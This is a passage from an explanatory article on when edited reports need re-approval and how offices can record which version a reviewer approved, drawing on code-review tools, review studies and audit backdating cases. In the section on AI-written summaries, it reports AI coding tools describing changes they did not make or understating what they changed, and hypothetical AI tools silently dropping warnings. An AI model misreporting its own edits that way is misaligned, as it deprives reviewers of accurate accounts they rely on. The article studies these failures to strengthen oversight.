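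This calculation leaves out the time needed to decide which six changes to flag. Checking all 20 at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, which reduces the time saved by reviewing only six. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer catches every material change she is shown. If she catches only half, reviewing all 20 prevents 0.1 more errors than reviewing six, instead of 0.2, and the break-even point doubles to 35 hours, which strengthens the case for reviewing only six.

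The 5 hours also assume that she reviews each change separately. She may not have to, because nobody relies on the versions in between. SLSA's requirement for two people to review code applies to the final version. If the analysis changes eight times between Monday and Friday, she can compare Friday's version with Monday's once, and some of the eight edits will have replaced or cancelled one another. An any-change rule then takes much less of her time, as long as the office leaves time for the check and then stops editing. Gerrit has a similar lock that stops new uploads while resource-intensive tests are running.

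### Who decides what kind of change it is?

The person who made an edit knows why she made it, but she is a poor choice to decide whether it needs a new approval, because she wants to finish. If she used an AI tool, the tool shouldn't decide either, because a tool that removed an asbestos warning as unimportant may well report that it removed nothing important.

A program can safely decide whether two texts are identical, and with a little more work it can check whether an edit matches its description. To test whether a rebase was trivial, Kempin's original code applied the old change to the new starting code and checked that the result was identical to what the author had uploaded. An office can use the same method. If the analyst says she only replaced "recieve" with "receive", a colleague can make that replacement in a copy of Monday's text and compare the copy with hers. Any difference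 means her description is incomplete.

When a program can't recognise a change, someone who knows the subject and took no part in the change should decide whether it needs a new approval. If that person isn't sure, the change should go to the approver, because writing two lines to the head of purchasing takes less time than debating whether the change is material.

SLSA allows an organisation to grant a standing exception from review to a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the outside software a project uses. The exception suits only automation that works in explicitly defined contexts and that no single person can influence. A program that only updates page numbers could qualify, but an AI drafting tool usually would not, because anyone who types a request influences what it writes.

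Someone also has to choose the rule and protect it. GitLab now removes approvals by default when a proposal changes, but it used to keep them, according to an older edition of its documentation. A team that never looked at the setting could therefore have had either rule, depending on when it started. GitLab also lets users override approval rules for a single proposal unless an administrator prevents it. Microsoft (2026) says it is very easy to misconfigure what happens when someone changes an approved proposal, and that settings managed by hand often drift. An office that uses a shared folder has no such setting, but its staff can forget the rule just as easily.

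### Small edits that add up

Small edits to a document can add up in the same way as small model updates. Suppose the price of Option A rises five times by $60,000, or about 1.5% each time, as the builder adds doors, lighting and other items. After four rises A costs $4.34m and is still cheaper than B, but the fifth takes it to $4.40m and it no longer is. Someone who compares each version only with the previous one never sees a change of more than $60,000.

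The solution is again to compare each new version with the last one a person approved. A version with a carried-over approval shouldn't become the new baseline, because nobody read it.

Even exact rules can let authors keep an approval by splitting a change. The rule in Trusted Firmware's *Migrate label configs to copy conditions* keeps a vote after a new commit message or after a trivial rebase. It doesn't cover the two together, so an author loses the vote by making both changes in one upload but keeps it by making them in two. Google's developers knew that authors could do this. Gerrit's *Add ChangeKind for trivial rebase with commit message update* added a kind for the combined change, partly because tools sometimes edit the message automatically during a rebase. The developers left the existing kind unchanged because some projects might want a new message to trigger another review.

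Here the loophole does little harm because the diff is identical either way. With prose, an AI tool could shorten a warning in one edit, move it to a footnote in the next, and delete the footnote in a third.

### Approving only the part that changed

When several people have approved different parts of a report, a change to one part needn't require all of them to approve again. GitLab can remove only the approvals of the *code owners*, the people responsible for the files that changed. In GitLab's *All configuring Remove approvals by Code Owners if their files changed*, a user says that removing every approval works reasonably well when a proposal needs only one approval, but that when it needs several, getting them all back takes significant effort. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a related feature that can require approval from up to 15 teams, each responsible for certain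 files.

The same GitLab user pointed out that if a project has no list of code owners, GitLab removes no approvals, whatever changes. An office that tries partial re-approval could have the same problem with any part of a document that has no named reviewer. Those parts should go back to the person who approved the whole document.

A list of pages doesn't show which parts of a report depend on others. If the analyst changes A's price in the cost table, the finance officer has to check the table again. The head of purchasing also has to approve the recommendation on page one again, even if its wording is the same, because it depends on that table. The office should therefore record which tables and sources each approval relies on. For a short document, asking everyone to look again may be easier.

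The reviewer should also label a partial approval as partial, for example "Cost table re-checked Thursday; rest approved Monday." A new "Approved, Thursday" at the top suggests that someone read the whole document on Thursday.

### When approvals should expire

Gerrit's main conditions for keeping an approval concern what changed and who changed it, not how long ago a reviewer voted. Unedited code mostly does what it did last month, but a price comparison goes out of date even without edits because the builders' costs change and their offers expire.

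An expiry date is a crude protection against outside changes that nobody reports. It works best when it is based on the content of the analysis. If A's quote is valid for 60 days and B's for 30, the approval shouldn't outlast B's quote. A general rule such as "all approvals last a year" is easier to remember, but a year would be far too long for this analysis and might be needlessly short for a history of the library building.

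Many approvals already contain a limit. "Approved for Friday's council meeting" doesn't cover a meeting in June, so if the council postpones the item, someone should check the quotes and approve the analysis again. This often takes only a few minutes, but the approver should record what she checked rather than just change the date.

### Emergencies

Sometimes an edit can't wait for approval. Suppose that an hour before Friday's meeting, a clerk notices that the refurbishment analysis contains a builder's home address, and the head of purchasing is on a plane. Leaving the address in would do more harm than removing it without her approval.

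Code-hosting services allow for urgent edits by letting some people bypass the rules. On GitHub, administrators can bypass them by default, although a project can turn this off. GitHub's newer rulesets let a project name the people, teams or apps that may bypass them. Naming them is better for an office, because seniority doesn't make someone a good judge of urgent edits.

The exception should cover only the urgent change. The clerk removes the address, and a colleague compares the result with Monday's version to check that nothing else has changed. GitHub's compromise is useful here because someone other than the editor checks the last edit while the earlier approvals stay in place. The clerk shouldn't ask an AI tool to "remove personal details", because it might also remove the name of the surveyor whose report supports the cost estimate. If the clerk finds a wrong price instead of an address,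 he should take the item off the agenda or tell the councillors about the error, since a new price could change the recommendation.

The office should then mark the papers "Address removed after approval; not yet reviewed by the head of purchasing". When she lands, she reviews the change, and the office records her decision and the time she made it. Gerrit lets people vote on a change after it has been merged, but they can't lower an earlier vote, because that would give the false impression that a later vote can change the past. The head of purchasing must likewise be free to object afterwards, but her objection should be a new entry that leaves Monday's approval in the record.

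SLSA also treats a lapse in a control as part of the record. If a project changes its code while a control is switched off, it can't claim that the control applied throughout, and has to start counting again from a new version. An office can count its emergency edits. One or two a year are probably real emergencies. If there is one before every council meeting, the deadline for papers is too late, or the normal route to approval is too slow.

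## Does a second review catch what changed?

Sending a changed report back to its approver protects people only if she finds the problems in the new version. That depends on what she reads, what she checks it against and how many other changes she has to review.

Suppose page six of the libraries report says closing the branch would save $180,000 a year. Page eight puts the yearly cost of a mobile library at $160,000, and page one says the saving would pay for one. On Tuesday, an analyst corrects the saving to $140,000 and asks an AI tool to tidy page six. The tool drops a sentence saying the council must pay rent on the building for three more years. The claim on page one is now false, although nobody edited it, and the warning about the rent is missing.

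The head of libraries could read all twelve pages again, read only the marked changes, or read an AI tool's summary of them.

### Reading everything again

If she reads the full text, she will see the claim on page one, the new saving on page six and the cost on page eight, and may notice that they are no longer consistent. She will probably not notice that the sentence about the rent is gone, because nothing in Tuesday's text shows that it was ever there. *For the record*, a review of research on speech tools that write clinical notes, gives the same reason why omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

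Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. Litvak did not test human reviewers or count false alarms, but a person who has only the new version also has no earlier text to compare it with.

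Rereading a figure also doesn't verify it. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts, some with planted errors, that were based on company accounts. It could look up a limited number of individual lines in the accounts. Across 25 faulty drafts at each limit, the model caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that these results aren't direct evidence about people. Still, the head of libraries can't tell from page six alone whether $140,000 is right.

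### Reading only the changes

A marked copy shows her the rent warning crossed out and the old saving next to the new one. She can read it in a few minutes. But page one has no marks, so she will catch the false claim only if she remembers that it depended on the saving.

Marks also become less useful as an AI tool rewrites more. If it rephrases every sentence on page six, the deletion of the rent warning is one of dozens, most of them harmless.

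A second AI tool could look for passages that no longer agree with each other, but it would miss many of them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into scientific papers. The checker found 60% of them, including 66.7% of those in formulas but only 53.8% of those in cross-references, probably the closest category to the claim on page one. With so few mistakes in each category, that gap could be chance. The checker's reports on real papers were fairly reliable, as people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported. The head of libraries should therefore look at whatever such a tool flags, and still do her own check when it flags nothing.

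### Reading an AI-written summary

A summary is the quickest to read, but even an honest one, such as "Corrected the savings estimate and tidied page six", can hide both faults.

Programmers often get such summaries, because AI coding tools describe their own work when they submit a *pull request*, a proposed change to a program. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared 23,247 of these descriptions with the changes they accompanied. They gave each pair a score from 0 to 1:

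*s* = 0.3*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.3*c*

Here *a* measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, *b* whether the kinds of file it mentions did change, and *c* whether its wording suits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch. 1.7% of the descriptions scored that low, ranging from 0.4% for the tool Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The score is crude because it doesn't test what the code means. Among 600 pull requests that the researchers also judged by hand, the score found only 55% of the serious mismatches, and about a quarter of its warnings were false. A summary that describes nine changes accurately and leaves out the tenth could easily pass.

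The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the main problem was that the description claimed a change the tool had not made. Another 22.0% understated what had changed, and 18.8% contained boilerplate or unfinished text. Understatement is the most dangerous problem for re-approval, because the reader has no reason to look for a change the description leaves out.

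Summarising changes also means judging which ones matter, and the tool may lack the rule that makes a change important. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a handful of short programs. An AI reviewer caught every textbook bug. When the bug broke a trade-specific convention, such as how to count days when dividing up an insurance premium, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the convention. Each test used only five programs, so the percentages are rough. At the council, the missing rent warning might matter mainly because a standing rule sends long leases to another committee, and the tool could not get that rule from the report.

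### Choosing between them

None of these experiments gave one group of reviewers the full text, another the marked changes and a third a summary. Judging only by what each method shows the reviewer, marked changes are better for finding deletions and the full text for finding contradictions.

For most edits, it makes sense to start with the marked copy and then follow each changed figure or claim through the rest of the document. In the libraries report, a search for "saving" would lead her to page one in seconds. A summary can help her navigate a long list of changes, as long as she also reads the list. If an AI tool has reorganised the whole report, she needs to read all of it with Monday's version beside her.

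Whether a full reading is worth the time depends on how often the quicker methods would miss something. *Counting the Bandages* told its AI reviewer to treat a look-up as costing 3 minutes and a missed error as costing 10 hours. Nine look-ups take 27 minutes, so a complete check pays if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of the drafts are wrong. That assumes a complete check catches everything. For a person who doesn't, a full reading pays if

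*p* > *t* ÷ (*d* × *L*)

where *p* is the chance that a fault remains after the quicker check, *t* the extra reading time, *d* the chance that she finds the fault, and *L* the time it costs the council if she doesn't. If a full reading takes 30 more minutes, she finds half of such faults and each missed one costs 20 hours of work, the threshold is 30 ÷ 600, or 5%. Few offices know their own *p*, but they can estimate it by reading a sample of approved reports in full.

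### Following a wrong suggestion

An AI summary that ends "no material changes" is advice, and people often follow bad advice from a machine. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

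| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A warning may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

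These figures probably don't apply directly to offices. Rating a mammogram is a difficult visual judgement, and the radiologists had no earlier approved version to compare it with. The head of libraries can check the marked copy to see whether a summary left out the rent warning. If she reads the summary first, though, she may check less carefully, so she should note her own concerns before reading it.

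Good advice can also draw reviewers' attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The help increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and it saved them no time. An AI-written list of changes to a council report could have a similar effect if nearly all the changes are to punctuation.

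A label such as "edited with AI" may not make reviewers more careful. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the label said the author had used AI and whether it gave a junior or a very senior job title. The AI label made no detectable difference to the ratings or the number of comments, but engineers rated identical code as slightly better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior colleague had written it.

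Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and some may not have noticed the label, so the label might have more effect elsewhere. The study didn't report how many planted bugs each person found. The effect of the job title fits the Alabama case, where William Cranford didn't check his supervisor's additions.

Human reviewers can still correct a great deal if they have time and know what the doctor and patient said. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also covers simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

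### When reviewers have too much to approve

Many reviewers lack time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were each submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. There were also more developers, so the total was 3.1 times as high. The pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

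| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests that went through without a human comment roughly quadrupled (3.1 × 79% ÷ 61%).

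A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read carefully, and the company's rough measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, and that a steady merge rate means little once review has become more lenient. The figures are even less reassuring for an office, because a report with the wrong savings figure on page one will still look fine, whereas a program with a serious bug may crash.

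At the company, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same authors, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a larger study of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on public projects, though they point out that project members may have read some of them without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in code from organisations that develop AI, AI-assisted pull requests had a lower rate of human review than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The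 gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A few very active contributors may therefore account for most of it, which would make it easier to fix than a general loss of care.

### Does repeated approval turn into clicking?

Frequent re-approval could train people to click "approve" out of habit, because someone who has approved a report four times this week expects to approve it a fifth time.

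Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this effect in 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI tools on public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on particular lines of code became about 22% less frequent between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth, and they tended to fall most among the people whose approval rates rose most. On the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone.

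The researchers think habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust. The evidence supports that explanation less strongly than they suggest, because they didn't measure whether the AI tools' code improved, and the tools were updated during the study. Better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments. The change wasn't universal either, as 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

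Similar doubts apply to the prompts that AI tools show before they take an action such as deleting a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied how software practitioners respond to these prompts and concluded that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A Mondaq legal commentary considers a reviewer who can reject an AI output but has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day. Her approval would look the same in the log as one from a reviewer who had an hour per item.

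These studies make the objection plausible but don't settle it for re-approval, because they followed people through a stream of different changes rather than successive versions of one document. Someone reading a fifth version knows the report better than a newcomer, which could help her spot a change or lead her to see what she remembers instead of what is there.

### Asking for fewer and better reviews

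The simplest solution is to ask for re-approval less often, with a rule for which changes need it. If the reviewers in He and colleagues' study are typical, people comment on a roughly fixed number of items and approve the rest without comment, so removing trivial requests should leave more attention for the others. This is an inference from one company's records, and none of these studies tested whether cutting the number of requests helps reviewers find more errors.

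Two related ideas are to freeze a document before sign-off and to review its changes in one batch. The council might stop edits to Friday's papers at noon on Wednesday, so that the head of libraries reads one final version instead of five provisional ones. These studies didn't test freezes or batches either. Freezing has little downside if staff can still correct serious errors, but a batch can grow too large to check. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, surveyed 75 software practitioners, whose median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines of code, about ten times what common guidelines suggest. The survey didn't measure how many errors they would find in a review of that size. For a report, grouping the changes by subject, with all the cost figures together, is probably safer than sending one long list.

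Some indirect evidence supports using a second reviewer. If two people each catch half of the errors, together they catch 75% if their misses are independent, but may catch barely more than half if they share the same blind spots. Litvak's AI reviewers overlapped only partly, with all the systems together catching 93 errors and the best one alone catching 71. In medicine, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes double reading as slow and costly, and says that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors. Senior radiologists at large Chinese hospitals check more than 100 reports a day on average, which leaves less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

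A second reviewer adds little if she relies on the first, as William Lunsford did when he approved the second Alabama motion in about fifteen minutes. She should write down her findings before she sees the first reviewer's. Given what Butler and colleagues found about job titles, hiding who made the change until she has finished may also help.

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are still reading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving approvers harmless but materially wrong requests from an AI system and blocking the action if they approve one. It also proposes tracking how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject what they see. These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret on their own because, unlike planted errors, they have no known right answer. Thirty quick approvals in a row may mean that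 all thirty documents were good.

Researchers have often used planted errors to measure how well people and AI tools review, but none of these experiments shows whether the tests make people more careful afterwards. Ten planted errors are also too few to measure one person's performance precisely. If the head of libraries catches six of them, her true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 85%, at 95% confidence. The council would learn more by pooling results across all its approvers, who might also accept the tests more readily if nobody used them to rank individuals. Unless someone keeps a list of the planted errors and works only on copies, the council could publish one.

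Yu and colleagues suggest moving reviewers around and taking a second look at long runs of approvals, but they tested neither. Another option is to require a comment with every approval, as Butler and colleagues had to do partway through their experiment because some engineers had left no comments even on code with planted bugs. Everyone then had to write something, but "looks fine" would have satisfied the requirement. Asking approvers to name the figure they checked and the source they checked it against would rule out such a generic comment, though they could still make up the details.

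## How can a record show which version the reviewer checked?

An *approval record* links a reviewer, a time, a scope of checking and a decision to one version. If the head of libraries replies "Looks good, go ahead" to an email about the libraries report, the council knows who approved it and when. But by Friday the shared folder may hold four versions of the report, with no way to tell from her reply which one she approved.

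Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, give an invented example of a record that doesn't show which version was approved. An advertising agency emails a campaign to a client in July, and the client's marketing chief replies "looks great let's go". Six months later, the campaign is running and a new marketing chief says the tagline isn't the one the company approved. The agency has a chat thread, comments in a design tool and two emails, but nobody can find the text that the first marketing chief approved, and that person has left.

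### Seven steps

The council could protect itself in seven steps, and software can do most of the work.

1. Freeze the report. The analyst replaces live tables with fixed text, exports the report as a PDF and moves it to a folder where nobody can overwrite it.
2. Compute the PDF's hash.
3. Send the approver that PDF, not a link to the shared document.
4. Record who she is, her role, the time, what she checked, what she decided and for what use.
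5. Sign the record.
6. Store it where any later change will show.
7. Just before the report goes out, compare its hash with the one in the record. This comparison is the *release check*.

If the clerk computes the hash on Wednesday for an approval given on Monday, the hash identifies Wednesday's file, which may differ from the one the reviewer approved. The analyst should export the PDF only once, because PDF programs usually store the export time in the file, which gives a second export of the same text a different hash.

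Someone has to keep the PDF, since nobody can reconstruct the text from a hash. A program could also compare the outgoing file directly with the stored one, without a hash. But a hash fits on one line of an email, and the council can give it to an outsider without revealing a confidential report.

### A sample record

Suppose the analyst replaces the table of visitor numbers on Tuesday, and the head of libraries approves the new version on Wednesday after checking what changed. The record might look like this, with invented details and each hash shortened from 64 characters.

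| Field | Entry | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document | Libraries report, version 2, 12 pages | Essential |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 9c41…e07b | Essential |
| Stored copy | "Approved" folder, read-only | Essential |
| Reviewer and role | Ruth Amadi, head of libraries, as approver | Essential |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 14:20, UTC−5 | Essential |
| Purpose | Council meeting, 9 October 2026 | Essential |
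| Scope of checking | Visitor table against branch returns; pages 1 to 4 reread; pages 5 to 12 not reread | Essential |
| Decision | Approved | Essential |
| Earlier version | 52ab…71fd, approved 5 October 2026 | Essential after a change |
| Change and reason | Analyst replaced visitor table, 6 October, 9:10; late returns from one branch | Essential after a change |
| Sources | Branch returns spreadsheet, 03d8…b6c2 | Optional |
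| Model version | Supplier's dated model name; run on 1 October | Optional |
| Prompt | Saved as a text file, e5f0…19aa | Optional |
| Signature and timestamp | Attached | Optional |

The essential fields are those that let the council establish who approved which file for what use. Wednesday's record also needs to identify the earlier version, because the head of libraries is relying on Monday's reading for pages 5 to 12. Without that reference, a reader might assume that nobody had read those pages.

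The optional fields are useful when something outside the report turns out to be wrong. If the supplier admits that a model misread tables in September, the council can search its records for every report the model drafted. Software should fill in the model version and the prompt, because a colleague who types them from memory a week later will probably get them wrong. Recording the sources becomes essential if the conclusion depends on data that someone may correct.

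A record can follow a published format without showing which version the reviewer checked. *Compliance Receipts Profile* (2026), a work-in-progress draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers records of decisions by AI agents. It builds on a general receipt format that requires only the type, the issuer and the time of issue. A receipt with just those three fields would be valid in that format but would not identify any file.

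### Describing what the reviewer checked

The scope of checking is the hardest field to fill in well, because "reviewed" could mean that the reviewer recalculated every figure or only read the first page.

Reviewers of AI-written mathematics ran into this problem in August 2026, after OpenAI published proofs of ten results that one of its models had produced. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compared 18 assessments of individual chapters. None reported a confirmed, surviving error in a main result, but the depth of checking varied. One reviewer of the first chapter checked a central constant and the consistency of the argument but did not claim to have reworked every estimate. Two reviewers of the eighth chapter confirmed no error, yet one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because some steps were too compressed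 to check. A record containing only "no errors found" would have hidden these differences.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose that every review start with a standard header. It would give the exact version of the manuscript, its *checksum* (a short code that, like a hash, depends on the file's contents), the date, the reviewer's expertise, the scope of checking, any use of AI and anything left unresolved. The council can easily adopt the last item, and a note such as "Pages 5 to 12 not reread" is more useful to the next person than another line about what went well.

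The header would also name the version of any formal proof. OpenAI's model had rewritten the results in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step. A successful check covers the Lean statement, and a person still has to confirm that it means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. Similarly, if a finance officer checks a spreadsheet and a colleague then copies its totals into a report, the officer's record should name the spreadsheet she checked.

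The proposal comes from experience with one project, and Sienicki and Sienicki haven't tested whether such headers improve reviews. They also organised the project and wrote some of its material, so they are not independent judges of it.

### Signing the record

Anyone who can edit a spreadsheet can type "Ruth Amadi" into it. A *digital signature* is much harder to fake. It uses two keys, which are long numbers that a program generates as a pair. The head of libraries keeps the private key secret and gives colleagues the public key. When she approves the report, her software computes a hash of the approval record and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the record.

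The head of libraries should sign the whole record. Her signature will then stop matching the record if an analyst later changes the scope from "pages 1 to 4 reread" to "all pages reread". If she signed only the PDF, someone could change the purpose or the scope next to it without affecting her signature.

A valid signature shows that someone signed this exact record with the reviewer's private key. It doesn't show that the reviewer was at the keyboard, so the software should ask her to prove her identity each time she signs, as in the draft Annex 11.

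### Backdated sign-offs

The time in a record usually comes from the signer's own computer, and people can change that time. The best evidence that they do comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies.

The PCAOB's *In the Matter of Heber Maughan, CPA* (2025) describes an auditor who learned in December 2019 that inspectors were coming. In late January 2020, he created three work papers for an audit of a client's 2018 accounts, more than eight months after the deadline for completing the file. He backdated the sign-offs in two of them to February and March 2019, before either document existed.

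He did something similar when inspectors returned in 2023. For each of three audits, he made an index showing when a second reviewer had supposedly signed off each work paper. The dates were in March, April and August 2022, but he had created several of the papers in December 2022 or later. He also converted the papers to PDF before he handed them over. The PCAOB barred him from auditing for registered firms and fined him $10,000. It would have fined him $75,000 if he could have afforded it. He settled without admitting or denying the findings.

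The rules would have let Maughan add papers late. At the time, an audit firm had 45 days after releasing its report to complete the file. Anyone who added to the file after that had to give the date, their name and the reason. The sample record includes the same details after a change.

An index of titles and dates is easy to forge because someone can list a document before it exists, whereas a hash can be computed only from a finished file. Maughan could still have computed the hashes in 2023 and put 2022 dates beside them, so a hash prevents backdating only if the date comes from a source the signer doesn't control.

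Some auditors have also changed their computers' clocks. According to the PCAOB, staff at Raines & Fischer created or altered work papers before inspections in 2020 and 2022, then changed the clocks and printed documents to PDF to hide it. The firm and three partners paid $465,000 in fines. The Auditor Liability Bulletin, a law firm's blog, reports that staff also backdated sign-offs. In a 2017 decision on the auditors Kabani & Company, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described people who reset internal clocks, backdated their signatures and added or falsified hundreds of audit documents.

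A date the signer forgets about can reveal that a record was altered. Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Hits Audit Partner with Record $150,000 Penalty* describes a firm where about 80 of 145 work papers had false sign-offs. The partner denied altering them, but inspectors had seen modification dates in the firm's audit software that suggested otherwise.

The PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight* reports improper changes to audit files at a range of firms, including members of global networks. Regulators publish only the cases they catch, so these cases don't show how common backdating is. Auditors facing an inspection also have a much stronger motive to backdate than a head of libraries who forgot to sign something on Monday.

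A *trusted timestamp* takes the time from an outside clock. The council's software sends the hash of the approval record to a timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the two together and sends them back. The service never receives the record. Anyone can later confirm that the record existed by that time. Maughan couldn't have obtained a March 2019 timestamp in January 2020 without the service's help.

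A timestamp shows only the latest date a record could have been written, so a record timestamped today could be years old. A missing timestamp is suspicious only if the office normally gets one for every approval.

### Logs that expose changes

Even a signed and timestamped record can disappear. For example, if the head of libraries rejected the report on Monday and approved it on Wednesday, someone might want to hide Monday's record from the council.

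In a *chained log*, each entry includes the hash of the one before. Let *r*ₖ be record number *k* and H the method for computing hashes. The hash of each entry is

*h*ₖ = H(*r*ₖ, *h*ₖ₋₁)

If someone edits or removes record 40 in a log of 200, the hash stored in record 41 no longer matches, and a program that checks the chain will detect the mismatch.

A person who controls the whole log can make the hashes match again by recomputing them all from entry 40 onwards, which takes less than a second. They can also delete the newest entries without breaking the chain. The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside. If the clerk emails it to the council's external auditor every Friday, anyone who rewrites earlier entries will produce a hash that differs from the auditor's copy. If each approver's signature also covers the previous entry's hash, a forger needs the private key of everyone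 who signed later.

### The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

Shahid and colleagues, of the company Brightbeam AI, combine most of these parts in CHAP, published as a public draft (version 0.2) in June 2026. CHAP specifies the messages that people and AI tools exchange when they work on a task together, such as messages to assign the task, submit a draft, or approve or reject the result. A central program called the Coordinator checks each message against the rules and adds it to a log. It has to save a task's new status and the log entry together, so that a task can't become "approved" without a record of who approved it.

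CHAP distinguishes a document from its versions. Two drafts of the libraries report would share a `logical_id`, which stays the same through every revision. Each could also have its own `instance_id`, which must equal the hash of the draft's contents or derive from it. To check whether Friday's report was the one approved on Monday, a reader would compare their `instance_id` values.

In the advertising example, the client signs an approval that contains the hash of the final campaign. If the campaign later changes, the signature remains valid because it covers the approval message, which hasn't changed. Shahid and colleagues are therefore not quite right that any change to the campaign would invalidate the signature. A program can detect the change by comparing the altered campaign's hash with the one in the message, but it would miss the change if it tested only the signature.

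Some of the draft's examples leave the hash out. In one, a drug company investigates a drop in air pressure on a filling line, and its Qualified Person then approves the batch for release. The sample approval gives the reason and the type of signature but identifies the decision only by its `logical_id`, which every version would share. An inspector would have to work out from other entries which version the Qualified Person had approved. The exact version probably matters most in this example, so the omission suggests that software should require the hash instead of leaving it to whoever writes the message.

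CHAP has a separate message for reviewers who change a draft and approve the result. It records the hash of the earlier draft, each edit, the reason and the final text. A log like that would have recorded the citations Matthew Reeves added in the Alabama case as his own edits, although someone would still have had to look them up. A reviewer can also mark whether an edit only rephrases the original decision or replaces it. In another invented example, a law partner raises a limit on liability from 12 months of fees to 24 and marks the edit as a replacement.

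The sample approvals have a field for the reason but no separate field for the scope of checking. The header that Sienicki and Sienicki propose is better on that point, but an office that adopted CHAP could add the field itself.

Brightbeam wrote two versions of the software in different programming languages, and both support all 39 operations and pass the same tests. This is reasonable evidence that two programs can exchange these records, though one company wrote both. Shahid and colleagues want an independent team to build a third version. They also say they need more negative tests, which check that software rejects bad messages. Those tests matter here because an approval record is only useful if the software refuses a file that doesn't match it. The draft reports no workplace trial, so there is no evidence yet that such records settle disputes or that busy reviewers fill them in properly.

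CHAP can use SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a more general architecture for signed statements, for outsiders who don't trust the organisation's own log. Someone signs a statement about a file or another item and registers the statement with a log service, which returns a receipt. A third party can use the receipt to verify that the statement is in the log. CHAP defines "approved", "rejected" and "approved with edits", which SCITT does not.

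SCITT's receipts are more useful for proving something to a regulator, while CHAP's messages are better for getting an organisation's own staff to record reviews consistently. The receipts are much less convincing if the organisation runs the log service itself, because it could then show different logs to different people. A council probably doesn't need SCITT or CHAP for a report on three libraries.

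### Checking the file before it goes out

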